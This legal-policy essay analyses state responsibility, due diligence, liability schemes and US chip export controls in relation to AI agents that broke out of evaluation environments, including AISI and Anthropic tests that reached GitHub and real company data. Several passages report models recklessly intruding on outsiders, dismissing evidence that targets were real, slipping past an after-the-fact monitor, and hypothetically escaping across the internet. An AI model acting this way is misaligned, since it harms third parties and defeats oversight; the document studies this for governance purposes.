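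Under Article 11, conduct counts as a state's own act if the state later adopts it as its own. In November 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The International Court did not treat the initial attack as an Iranian act, but it held that the continuing occupation became one after Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities approved it. Approval alone is usually not enough. If a White House official admired the agent's skill, that would not make the intrusion an American act, but a government that kept the stolen data and defended the theft as its own policy would probably be responsible.

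Germany's claim over an ordinary private test would therefore fail, because the company's conduct would not be attributable to the state. The attribution rule is deliberately narrow, since few governments would accept responsibility for everything their companies do.

### When the government runs the test

The AISI case is much easier because nobody would need to prove effective control. Article 4 treats the conduct of any state organ as the conduct of the state, whatever the organ's function. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, places AISI within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and AISI calls itself "a startup in government".

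Under Article 7, a state answers for an organ that acts in its official capacity, even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. Britain therefore could not defend itself by saying that it never authorised the agents to attack anyone. An honest mistake is not a defence either. In 1924 arbitrators held Britain liable for the actions of a railway official in the Cape Colony who, during the Boer War, had sent an American company's bridge materials to the wrong place because he was mistaken about who owned them.

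Britain's responsibility rests on AISI's own acts and omissions, so Britain could not escape it by arguing that Article 7 deals with officials and public bodies who overstep, and that an AI agent is neither. AISI set the task, opened the internet connection, had the developers' safeguards switched off and left the agents running without purpose-built live monitoring. It also admits that it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Without relying on the legal articles, Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also argued that AISI was responsible, because the operation was AISI's and not the developers'.

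Mythos 5 was involved in both Anthropic's and AISI's incidents, so a state can be responsible for what a model does in one test but not for what the same model does in another, depending on who runs the test. Governments could exploit this by outsourcing their tests. Article 4 would not cover a contractor, so a victim state would have to argue that the contractor was exercising delegated powers or was under the state's effective control.

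### Which rule did the intrusion break?

State responsibility requires a breach of an international obligation as well as attribution, and Britain's best defence is to dispute the breach. The agents did not use force. Nor did they unlawfully intervene in another state's affairs, because intervention requires coercion and AISI was not trying to make any government do anything. The remaining question is whether they violated another state's sovereignty.

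States disagree on whether sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace or only a principle behind other rules. Britain has said since 2018 that there is no separate rule against violating sovereignty through cyber operations. France said in 2019 that any unauthorised penetration of French systems by a state may breach its sovereignty. The African Union took a similarly strict view in 2024. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding guide to the law of cyber operations, treats sovereignty as a binding rule, but its experts could not agree whether an intrusion that breaks nothing violates it.

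The only affected organisation that AISI names is GitHub, an American company. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions violated its terms of service, but a breach of a website's terms is not a breach of international law. The US Defense Department's chief lawyer said in 2020 that the department's view of sovereignty had much in common with Britain's, so the United States would be unlikely to bring a claim. If the person in charge of the software project lived in Paris, France would have a claim under its own view of the law but not under Britain's. Only a court or a negotiated settlement could resolve that disagreement.

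### The duty to control private companies

Germany's better argument about the private developer is that the United States failed to supervise it. That failure would be the government's own, so Germany would not have to attribute the developer's conduct to the United States. The argument rests on due diligence, a state's duty under customary international law to take reasonable steps against serious cross-border harm by private actors.

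One of the earliest cases concerned fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, which damaged crops and timber across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States sent the dispute to arbitrators, who held in 1941 that no state may permit the use of its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. Canada owed compensation, although its government did not run the smelter. The arbitrators also limited how much sulphur dioxide the smelter could release in different seasons and weather, and required instruments to monitor compliance. International tribunals rarely regulate a factory this closely, and this one could do so only because both governments had asked it in advance for a permanent solution.

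In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but the court found that Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The court said a state must not "knowingly" allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

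*Pulp Mills*, from 2010, explains what due diligence requires of a regulator. Argentina complained about a Finnish company's mill on the Uruguayan bank of a shared river. The court held that a state needs suitable rules and also "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", covering both public and private operators. The state must assess the environmental impact of a risky industrial project before the project starts, and keep monitoring it afterwards. The court found that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly but had not breached its duty to prevent pollution, and the mill stayed open.

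In July 2025 all 15 judges of the same court supported a non-binding advisory opinion on climate change. They called the standard of due diligence stringent and said that a state may be responsible for failing to limit emissions by private companies. The required care depends on the state's capabilities, the available science, and both the probability and the severity of the harm. Considering both probability and severity would matter for AI, because a modest chance of a disaster could demand as much care as a high chance of a smaller loss.

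It is uncertain how far this reasoning applies outside environmental law. An article in Just Security argues that international law is technology-neutral and that its general rules already apply to AI, although it concedes that the means of enforcing them are "notoriously scarce". In 2015, however, a UN group of government experts listed a state's duty not to let others misuse its territory for cyber operations as a voluntary norm. Germany and Japan regard that duty as binding, while Israel and New Zealand have expressed doubts. The judges could also draw on decades of agreed science and several treaties on climate change, and nothing comparable exists for AI.

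The harm must also be serious. In Anthropic's most damaging case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. That is bad for the company, but probably not serious enough to put the United States in breach. If an agent disabled a German hospital, the harm would be serious enough.

### What a home state should now know and do

A state with jurisdiction over a developer could once have made a good defence that it did not "knowingly" allow such intrusions. It no longer can, because four major American developers disclosed intrusions within about two months, and technology executives had also been giving public warnings.

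Another intrusion is also foreseeable. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. It later concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When Anthropic recreated one type of test, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models still were about 30 percent of the time. A government that knows these figures and does nothing is knowingly putting other countries' networks at risk.

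The government could not learn much by waiting for complaints. Two of Anthropic's first three victims noticed nothing until the company told them. Google's incidents happened in May but did not become public until 18 September. Anthropic had to scan roughly 481 million transcripts to check for further incidents of its own, which no foreign government or victim could have done. If a state were responsible only for what it actually knew, its safest policy would be not to investigate. The best answer to that problem is the requirement of vigilance in *Pulp Mills*, which a regulator cannot meet if nobody has to report the tests.

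Reasonable measures would not be very demanding. The law could require developers and their contractors to verify that a dangerous test has no route to the internet, or to justify giving it one. It could also require them to monitor such tests live and report any intrusion within days, and it could let a regulator halt testing. Once told of an intrusion, the government would owe the affected country a prompt warning. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, and its new live monitors catch this behaviour reliably. One of its after-the-fact monitors missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real, so a statute that merely required monitoring might achieve little. AISI has since decided to require an active justification for internet access in each evaluation.

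All this would change how developers test models but would not stop them from training any particular model. A state can choose how to meet its due diligence obligation, and a court would hesitate to find that a ban was the only reasonable step.

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime of 2001, which binds the United States and the United Kingdom, already requires part of the necessary legislation. It obliges parties to criminalise intentional unauthorised access to computers, and to make companies liable in some cases where poor supervision let someone commit the offence for the company's benefit. But the convention was written with human offenders in mind. Staff who thought a test was isolated from outside systems did not intend an intrusion, and the AI agent that carried it out is not an employee.

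### Before anyone is hurt

Due diligence applies as soon as a serious risk is foreseeable, so a state cannot wait for the first disaster before it regulates. It is less clear whether another state can complain before a disaster happens. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case of 2007, the International Court held that the duty to prevent genocide arises when a state learns of a serious risk, but that the state breaches it only if genocide then takes place. Article 14 of the commission's articles takes the same approach to duties of prevention in general. On that view, a government that let a developer test a dangerous agent carelessly would not have breached a duty of prevention if the agent harmed nobody.

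Procedural duties help fill this gap. In 2015 the court found that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road beside a river on the Nicaraguan border without first assessing the environmental impact, although Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. By analogy, Germany might object that the United States had required no risk assessment before a dangerous test. The International Law Commission's separate 2001 articles on hazardous activities go further by requiring prior authorisation from the state, which amounts to licensing. But they cover only activities that risk harm through their "physical consequences", so they might cover an agent that could open a dam but would not cover one that copies customer records.

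*State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* argues that a state may also be responsible if it fails to ensure legal compliance when it develops or acquires military AI.

Human rights law gives individuals a separate way to hold a state responsible. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) argues that states have a duty to protect people from being killed or harmed by AI, and cites *Osman v United Kingdom*. In that 1998 case, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the police knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life. That test fits a threat to a particular person better than a diffuse danger to everyone. States also owe the duty mainly to people within their own jurisdiction, so it would help a Londoner suing Britain more than a German harmed by an agent in California.

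### Proof and courts

Causation seems easier to prove in these cases than in climate change cases, because developers keep detailed records of what their agents do. But a victim state still has to obtain those records. *Corfu Channel* helps a little, since the court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence when the direct evidence was under Albania's exclusive control.

Proving that the government's failure caused the loss is more difficult. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, but the court awarded no compensation for this because nobody had shown that Serbia would have averted the massacre if it had acted diligently. The climate opinion still requires the usual "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus", but treats this test as flexible enough for complicated harms. Germany would have an unusually good argument for causation,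 because if Anthropic is right that isolation would have prevented the intrusions, a law requiring verified isolation would probably have prevented them too.

However strong a claim is, an international court can hear it only if the states involved have consented to its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1985, during the *Nicaragua* case, and China does not accept it either. Britain accepts it with reservations, but only towards states that have also accepted it, so the United States could not rely on that acceptance to sue Britain over GitHub. Both governments would have to agree to a case, or a treaty between them would have to provide for one.

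An American victim of AISI's agents who sued Britain in a US court would face the obstacle of state immunity. In 2017 a US appeals court dismissed a Maryland man's claim that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware, because the alleged wrong had not occurred entirely within the United States. A victim of AISI's agents might do better in an English court, where people can sue the government for negligence.

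Judgments also tend to come late. The International Court can issue binding interim orders to prevent irreparable harm, but in 2006 it refused to make Uruguay suspend work on the pulp mills, because Argentina had not shown an imminent threat. The final judgment took four years. Britain won its compensation from Albania in 1949, but the two states did not settle the debt until the 1990s. A late judgment still has some value when data has been stolen, but it would come too late to stop an agent that was already spreading across the internet.

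### Reparation and countermeasures

A state responsible for a wrongful act must stop it if it is continuing, offer assurances against repetition where the circumstances call for them, and make full reparation for the injury. Reparation can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or giving satisfaction, such as an apology. After French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland in 1985, France apologised to New Zealand and paid it $7 million.

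For an AI intrusion, restoring the earlier situation might mean deleting copied data and repairing the victim's systems. Compensation would cover the cost of the investigation and any lost business. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agent had left behind, contacted other affected parties and changed its testing rules. Britain has therefore done much of what a court might order, without admitting that it broke international law. Assurances against repetition would probably constrain developers most, because the state might have to pass a law to provide them.

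If the responsible state refuses, an injured state can take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the responsible state comply. Countermeasures must not involve force, must be proportionate and as reversible as possible, and must end when the responsible state complies. The injured state normally has to demand compliance first, then give notice and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights.

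A countermeasure is legally directed at another state, but it may harm a private company. In 1978 France stopped Pan Am from switching to a smaller aircraft in London on its flights to Paris, which the United States regarded as a breach of their air services agreement. The United States prepared to ban some of Air France's flights to Los Angeles, and arbitrators accepted that this was a lawful response. Similarly, Germany could suspend a trade commitment to the United States and shut an American developer out of some market until the United States regulated the developer properly. Where no treaty protects the developer's access, Germany could restrict it without having to justify the restriction as a countermeasure. The European Commission, which has reportedly questioned Anthropic and OpenAI about the incidents, is relying on the EU's own law.

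A victim state might also want to break into the foreign data centre and switch the agent off. This would be lawful as a countermeasure only if the host state had committed a wrong. If the host had done everything reasonable and the agent had escaped anyway, the victim would have to plead necessity. The victim therefore has the weakest legal grounds for acting when the host has behaved well, even though the agent may be just as destructive. Governments could avoid this problem by consenting in advance to emergency shutdowns, and the US-China channel for AI incidents would be one place to negotiate such an agreement.

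Countermeasures also favour strong states. Germany could put some economic pressure on the United States, especially with the rest of the EU. A small country whose hospitals used the same American developer's models would hesitate to start such a dispute.

### Making the operator pay

Treaties on nuclear accidents and oil spills avoid most of these difficulties by letting victims claim compensation directly from the business that caused the damage. Victims do not have to prove fault or persuade a government to act.

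| | Nuclear accidents | Oil spills from tankers |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Operator of the plant | Registered owner of the ship |
| Must the victim prove fault? | No | No |
| Usual limit | Set by national law, above a treaty minimum | Rises with the ship's tonnage |
| Security | Compulsory insurance or other cover | Compulsory insurance for larger cargoes |
| Money above the limit | Public funds, in some treaties pooled between states | A fund paid for by oil importers |
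| Where victims sue | Usually where the accident happened | Where the damage happened |

The nuclear system began in the 1960s, when Western governments wanted to protect the public without deterring investors. It "channels" liability to the operator, so victims do not have to work out whether the reactor's designer or a parts supplier was at fault, and suppliers do not each need their own insurance. The oil treaties followed the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon* off Cornwall in 1967.

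Several scholars want something similar for AI. Cristian Trout proposed in 2024 that developers of the most advanced models carry limited, strict and exclusive liability for catastrophes, with compulsory insurance, as in nuclear liability law. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) examines nuclear and environmental liability, vaccine compensation and financial rescues. Tran identifies strict liability, channelling and pooled funds as features worth borrowing, but proposes no particular institution because rivalry between states makes agreement on one unlikely.

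The first difficulty is identifying the operator. Nuclear law makes the company that runs a reactor pay for damage, rather than the company that built it. If AI followed that rule, AISI would pay for its July test and Anthropic would owe nothing. Trout's version would charge the developer, which usually has more money and knows more about the model, but Anthropic would then pay for a test that another organisation designed and ran. A sensible treaty might charge whoever runs a model with its safeguards off, and the developer in other cases. That would at least have settled in advance any argument between the developers and Irregular over who pays, so that a victim would not have to wait.

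The existing treaties also provide compensation mainly for death, injury, property damage and some environmental and economic harm, whereas the 2026 intrusions mostly compromised data and credentials. An AI treaty would have to define which intrusions qualify for compensation, and probably set a minimum loss to exclude trivial claims.

Limits on liability make insurance possible, but they can leave victims with much less than they lost. When the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the treaties provided about €171 million in compensation. Spanish courts later assessed the losses at more than €1.5 billion. Losses from a catastrophic AI failure could exceed the combined assets of the developer and its insurers. Governments would then have to pay, and Tran doubts that public money should cover the risks of a private technology that does not clearly provide a public good.

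Insurance might still help prevent incidents. An insurer that could face a large claim has reason to inspect test environments and charge careless developers more, without waiting for a regulator. But insurers learnt to price oil spills from long experience of tanker accidents, and AI agents have produced few claims so far. One flaw in a popular model could also cause thousands of losses on the same day.

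States have been reluctant to join broader schemes. In 1993 the Council of Europe opened a convention on civil liability for dangerous activities in general. Nine states signed it, but none ratified it, and it never entered into force. The nuclear and oil treaties, which each covered a narrow subject and an identifiable industry, did better. This suggests starting with intrusions by AI agents and addressing other AI harms later.

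The oil treaties can also reach companies from countries that haven't joined them. A party must require proof of insurance from larger oil tankers that use its ports, whatever flag they fly. The United States never joined the 1992 oil treaties, yet an American tanker needs the certificate to unload in Rotterdam. Countries with large markets could likewise agree to admit only AI developers that carry insurance and accept claims in the courts of the country where the damage occurs. A developer in California would then have a reason to isolate its tests properly, even if the United States hadn't joined the agreement.

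## Export controls on AI chips and technology

A state that cannot give orders to a foreign developer may still control something the developer needs, as the United States does with AI chips. Since October 2022, US export controls have limited which chips Chinese developers may buy. A US statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises these controls, and no treaty requires them. They still apply to factories in Taiwan and data centres in Malaysia.

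### Why chips are easier to control than code

Baker pointed out that officials can count, trace and withhold chips. Chips are easier to control than algorithms because they have to be shipped, whereas a researcher can explain an algorithm over the telephone.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the supply chain for AI chips with the nuclear one. Each type of equipment that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The most advanced AI chips are about 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule can cover them without affecting the chips in phones or cars. Stockpiling advanced AI chips is also of little use, because newer generations soon make them uncompetitive.

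### How US rules reach a foreign factory

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls and keeps a list of goods that need a licence for certain destinations. For AI chips, the main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is on the list, and Nvidia's H100 and H200 both score about 15,800.

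BIS also names particular buyers on its Entity List. In October 2023 it added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In January 2025 it listed Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer. Zhipu kept releasing models and sold shares to the public in Hong Kong a year later, so a listing makes a developer's work harder but is not an order to stop.

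The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to some goods made abroad, such as a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes for a Chinese customer. A foreign-made item is subject to US law if its maker used certain American software or technology, or a plant whose major equipment derives from such technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory meets that description. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain, a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) therefore needs a BIS licence before it can supply the 13 listed entities.

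Foreign factories comply because they need American tools and customers. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for supplying Huawei with drives that the rule covered.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still needs the host government's consent to inspect companies abroad, but since October 2022 a government that refuses has risked its own companies' supplies. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* notes that BIS may tighten restrictions on companies whose governments prevent it from checking how they use the goods.

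### One sale of chips to Shanghai

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 10,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai. The chips' total processing performance (TPP) puts them on the Commerce Control List, so Nvidia needs a licence. Nvidia checks that the buyer is not on the Entity List and will not use the chips for military purposes.

Until January 2026, BIS would have presumed that the answer was no. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is within both limits, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips exceed the first. For an H200, officials now decide case by case if Nvidia can certify several things:

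- American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and factories will not divert capacity from them.
- Total shipments of the H200 to China and Macau will stay at or below half of what Nvidia has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer will screen its own customers and keep out unauthorised remote users.
- An independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment in the United States before it leaves.

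Nvidia must also list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. BIS and other agencies then approve or refuse the sale. If Nvidia has shipped 100,000 H200s in the United States, it can ship at most 50,000 to China, however many licences it requests.

Chips sold to China pass through an American laboratory on the way, so the United States can tax them as imports. In January 2026 the government put a 25 percent tariff on chips of this kind, which gives it a share of each sale to China.

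The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, so BIS would apply a presumption of denial if the same Shanghai company wanted the chips for its data centre in Malaysia. None of the policy's conditions concerns how the buyer tests its models or guards against losing control of them.

### From October 2022 to the rules in force

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first controls on 7 October 2022. They required a licence to sell China chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections and was legal to sell to China. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) brought such chips under the controls by dropping the test of connection speed. It also extended the licence requirement to companies with headquarters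 in China, wherever they operate.

Foundries were another gap in the controls. In 2024 investigators found chip parts made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC inside AI processors from Huawei, which had been on the Entity List since 2019. Another Chinese company had apparently ordered the parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled AI chip, unless there is evidence otherwise.

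In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued its most ambitious AI export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule would have required licences worldwide, with few limits for 18 close allies and caps on chips for most other countries. It also added the first control on the weights of some advanced closed models. Industry and several allied governments protested. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

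For the next 18 months, exporters were unsure which controls still applied. In mid-2026 BIS had to confirm that sales to Chinese-headquartered buyers anywhere outside the United States still needed a licence. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this requirement still applied because it predated the abandoned rule.

A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights, but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

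| Where the chips would go | Position since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| User in China, H200 or weaker | Licence, decided case by case if the conditions are met |
| User in China, stronger chips | Licence, with a presumption of refusal |
| Chinese-headquartered company elsewhere abroad | Licence, with a presumption of refusal |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence, with an exception for qualifying US-headquartered users |
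| Data centre renting a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies | Licence, wherever the data centre is |
| Buyer inside the United States | No export licence |

The restriction on rental is the biggest change. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese developer that could not buy a chip could therefore legally rent one in Malaysia, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts. BIS now restricts rental by controlling chip exports. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. Data centres already above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence.

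Twelve million TPP equals about 760 H100s. At the speed MIRI assumes, that many chips would take 15 days to reach the cap on training compute in its proposed treaty. So the rule prevents Chinese companies from renting the huge clusters that today's leading models need, but permits training runs that the treaty would ban.

Congress may soon make some of these controls harder to reverse. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects it to pass three measures by the end of the year. One would write into statute, for at least 18 months, the restriction on selling Blackwell chips to China. Because the executive has changed policy so often since 2022, this statute might matter more to a foreign government than another technical amendment.

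### How many chips get through?

Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months of 2025. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a single network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth.

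Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (NPR, 2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that smuggled chips had reached China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had obeyed the export rules.

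Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. In November 2023, three weeks after BIS extended the controls to Chinese-headquartered buyers worldwide, ownership of Megaspeed passed to a new Singaporean entity. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider, although it had no customers. Megaspeed ended the year with $5.7 million in cash but went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Its main customer was the Chinese company Alibaba. Suppliers needed no licence because the buyer was Singaporean on paper.

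McGuire, drawing on *New York Times* reporting, adds that Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. One possible source was Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Aivres can buy AI chips without a licence because the controls do not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but Huang did not give them a number.

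AI chips are suited to export controls mainly because officials can count them, but the law has mostly left the counting to sellers, who lose money when they refuse a customer. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found diversion small and insignificant, which now looks too optimistic. The November rule should at least stop exporters from ending their enquiries once they see a Singaporean address.

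Legal routes may have mattered as much as smuggling. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first rule. The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million chip parts that ended up with Huawei. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complained about Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Such remote use was lawful for most of the period he was describing.

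The controls have still had an effect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. A senior BIS official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia sells. But Scher and colleagues estimated that the American lead was still only about six months. So the controls seem to have raised costs and perhaps delayed Chinese developers somewhat, without preventing any of the major ones from training competitive models.

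### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would require a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, but would not cover foreigners who use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. It would exempt technology that is already public and give open-source exports a simpler procedure. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

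*MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. Beijing used such a list for leverage in August 2020, when it restricted exports of recommendation algorithms and thereby gained a say in any forced sale of TikTok.

The Chinese draft applies to China's own AI developers, whereas the American chip rules apply mainly to companies that make and sell hardware. Under the draft, a developer in Hangzhou might need permission to install its model in a data centre in Jakarta, but it would not need permission to train a larger model in China.

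### Can American law follow a chip abroad?

These rules come from national law, but international law may limit them. A state can plainly control what leaves its own ports. The foreign direct product rule is harder to justify, because it restricts what a Taiwanese company may sell to a Chinese one. Neither company is American, and the sale takes place outside American territory. The United States could point to the sale's effects on its security, but those effects are less immediate than the effects of price-fixing in the older American cases against foreign cartels.

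European governments disputed a similar claim in 1982, when President Reagan forbade foreign companies to supply equipment made with American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community objected that goods and technology have no nationality and give a state no jurisdiction over whoever holds them abroad. A court in The Hague ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver its goods despite the ban. Reagan lifted the measures that November.

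Governments have objected less strongly to the chip rules, partly because some of them share the American concern. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their own controls on chipmaking machines in 2023. The United States then exempted both countries from a wider rule on foreign-made machines, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Governments therefore have a strong reason to pass their own controls, because doing so can keep the United States from regulating their companies directly. Other powers can also copy the American practice of controlling foreign-made goods. In October 2025 China claimed control over some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, then suspended the rule for a year.

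### COCOM and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Allies can also agree on what to withhold. From 1949 the United States and its partners did this through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which met in Paris and eventually had 17 members. COCOM had no founding treaty. Its members agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, and each member enforced the lists under its own law. Any member could block another's request for an exception for a listed item.

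That veto worked only if companies told their governments the truth. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers, and described them falsely in its export application. After the sale became public in 1987, Congress restricted Toshiba's access to the American market, so the heaviest penalty for breaking the shared rule came from the national law of one member, the United States.

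COCOM closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Wassenaar has 42 participating states, and its lists cover conventional weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses. The participants add to the lists by consensus, but the arrangement is not legally binding, and each state decides alone whether to license a sale. A state that approves a sale another has recently refused should report it, but the other state cannot stop the sale.

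The Wassenaar Arrangement is also poorly suited to AI chips. Russia is a participant and can block changes to the control lists, while Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, is outside. COCOM is a better model for allies who want to deny chips to a rival, because its members agreed on who the rival was and could veto one another's sales. It is a poor model for restraining AI development in general, because it never assessed whether its own members were building something dangerous.

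### The chip rules under world trade law

Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on goods, forbids most restrictions on exports other than taxes, including those imposed through export licences. Panels have read it broadly. In 1988 one ruled against Japan for pressing its chipmakers not to export below cost, even though the government relied largely on informal guidance. Unless an exception applies, a rule that refuses licences for Chinese buyers by default almost certainly breaches Article XI, and probably also the duty to treat all members alike.

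The likely exception is Article XXI, which lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The action must concern nuclear materials, concern trade in arms or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, or be taken in time of war "or other emergency in international relations".

The United States has long maintained that each state decides for itself whether the WTO's national security exception applies. The first WTO panel to rule on the exception disagreed in 2019, in a case about Russia's limits on Ukrainian goods in transit. It held that a panel can decide objectively whether an emergency exists. If one does, the state has wide discretion, as long as it acts in good faith and its measure is plausibly connected to the emergency. The panel found that Russia had met these conditions and ruled in its favour. In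 2022 another panel rejected the American defence of steel and aluminium tariffs because it found that worldwide overcapacity in steel was not a serious enough emergency.

In December 2022 China requested consultations over the American chip rules, the first step in a WTO case. The United States answered that the WTO cannot review questions of national security. By late 2025 China had not asked for a panel, which is the next step.

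The American defence would be strongest for chips bound for the Chinese armed forces or their suppliers. To defend a general ban on sales to civilian cloud companies, the United States would have to argue that civilian chips indirectly supply the military, or that its relations with China amount to an emergency. Tension over Taiwan supports the emergency argument, but the United States also licenses H200s for China and collects a 25 percent tariff on them. A panel might ask why a tariff makes these sales acceptable if they threaten essential security.

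A victory at the WTO might bring China very little. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A state that loses before a panel can therefore stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing, as the United States did with the steel ruling. China also may not want a narrow reading of the security exception, because it might need the same defence for its own restrictions on rare earths. The best precedent for the United States dates from 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained that American export licences discriminated against it and the GATT members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1.

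### Chips only for states that accept safeguards

The US Bureau of Industry and Security does not ration chips domestically, so its chip rules put almost no limit on American developers. A company in Texas can buy 100,000 Blackwell chips without an export licence and use them to train any model it likes. US export law can, however, restrict access to a finished model, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

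Supporters of the controls sometimes argue that a longer American lead would improve safety, because the leading developers could slow down without being overtaken. That is possible, but politicians who defend the controls seldom make this argument. Scott, for example, opened the December hearing by calling AI a race that America must not lose. A longer lead would lead to more caution only if some other rule made developers use it for that purpose.

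Belfield proposes making export controls part of an international agreement modelled on Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids parties to export nuclear material to non-nuclear-weapon states unless international safeguards apply to it. Under this Secure Chips Agreement, parties would export large quantities of advanced AI chips only to states that an international AI agency had found to be complying with its safeguards. A state that was refused chips could regain access by complying.

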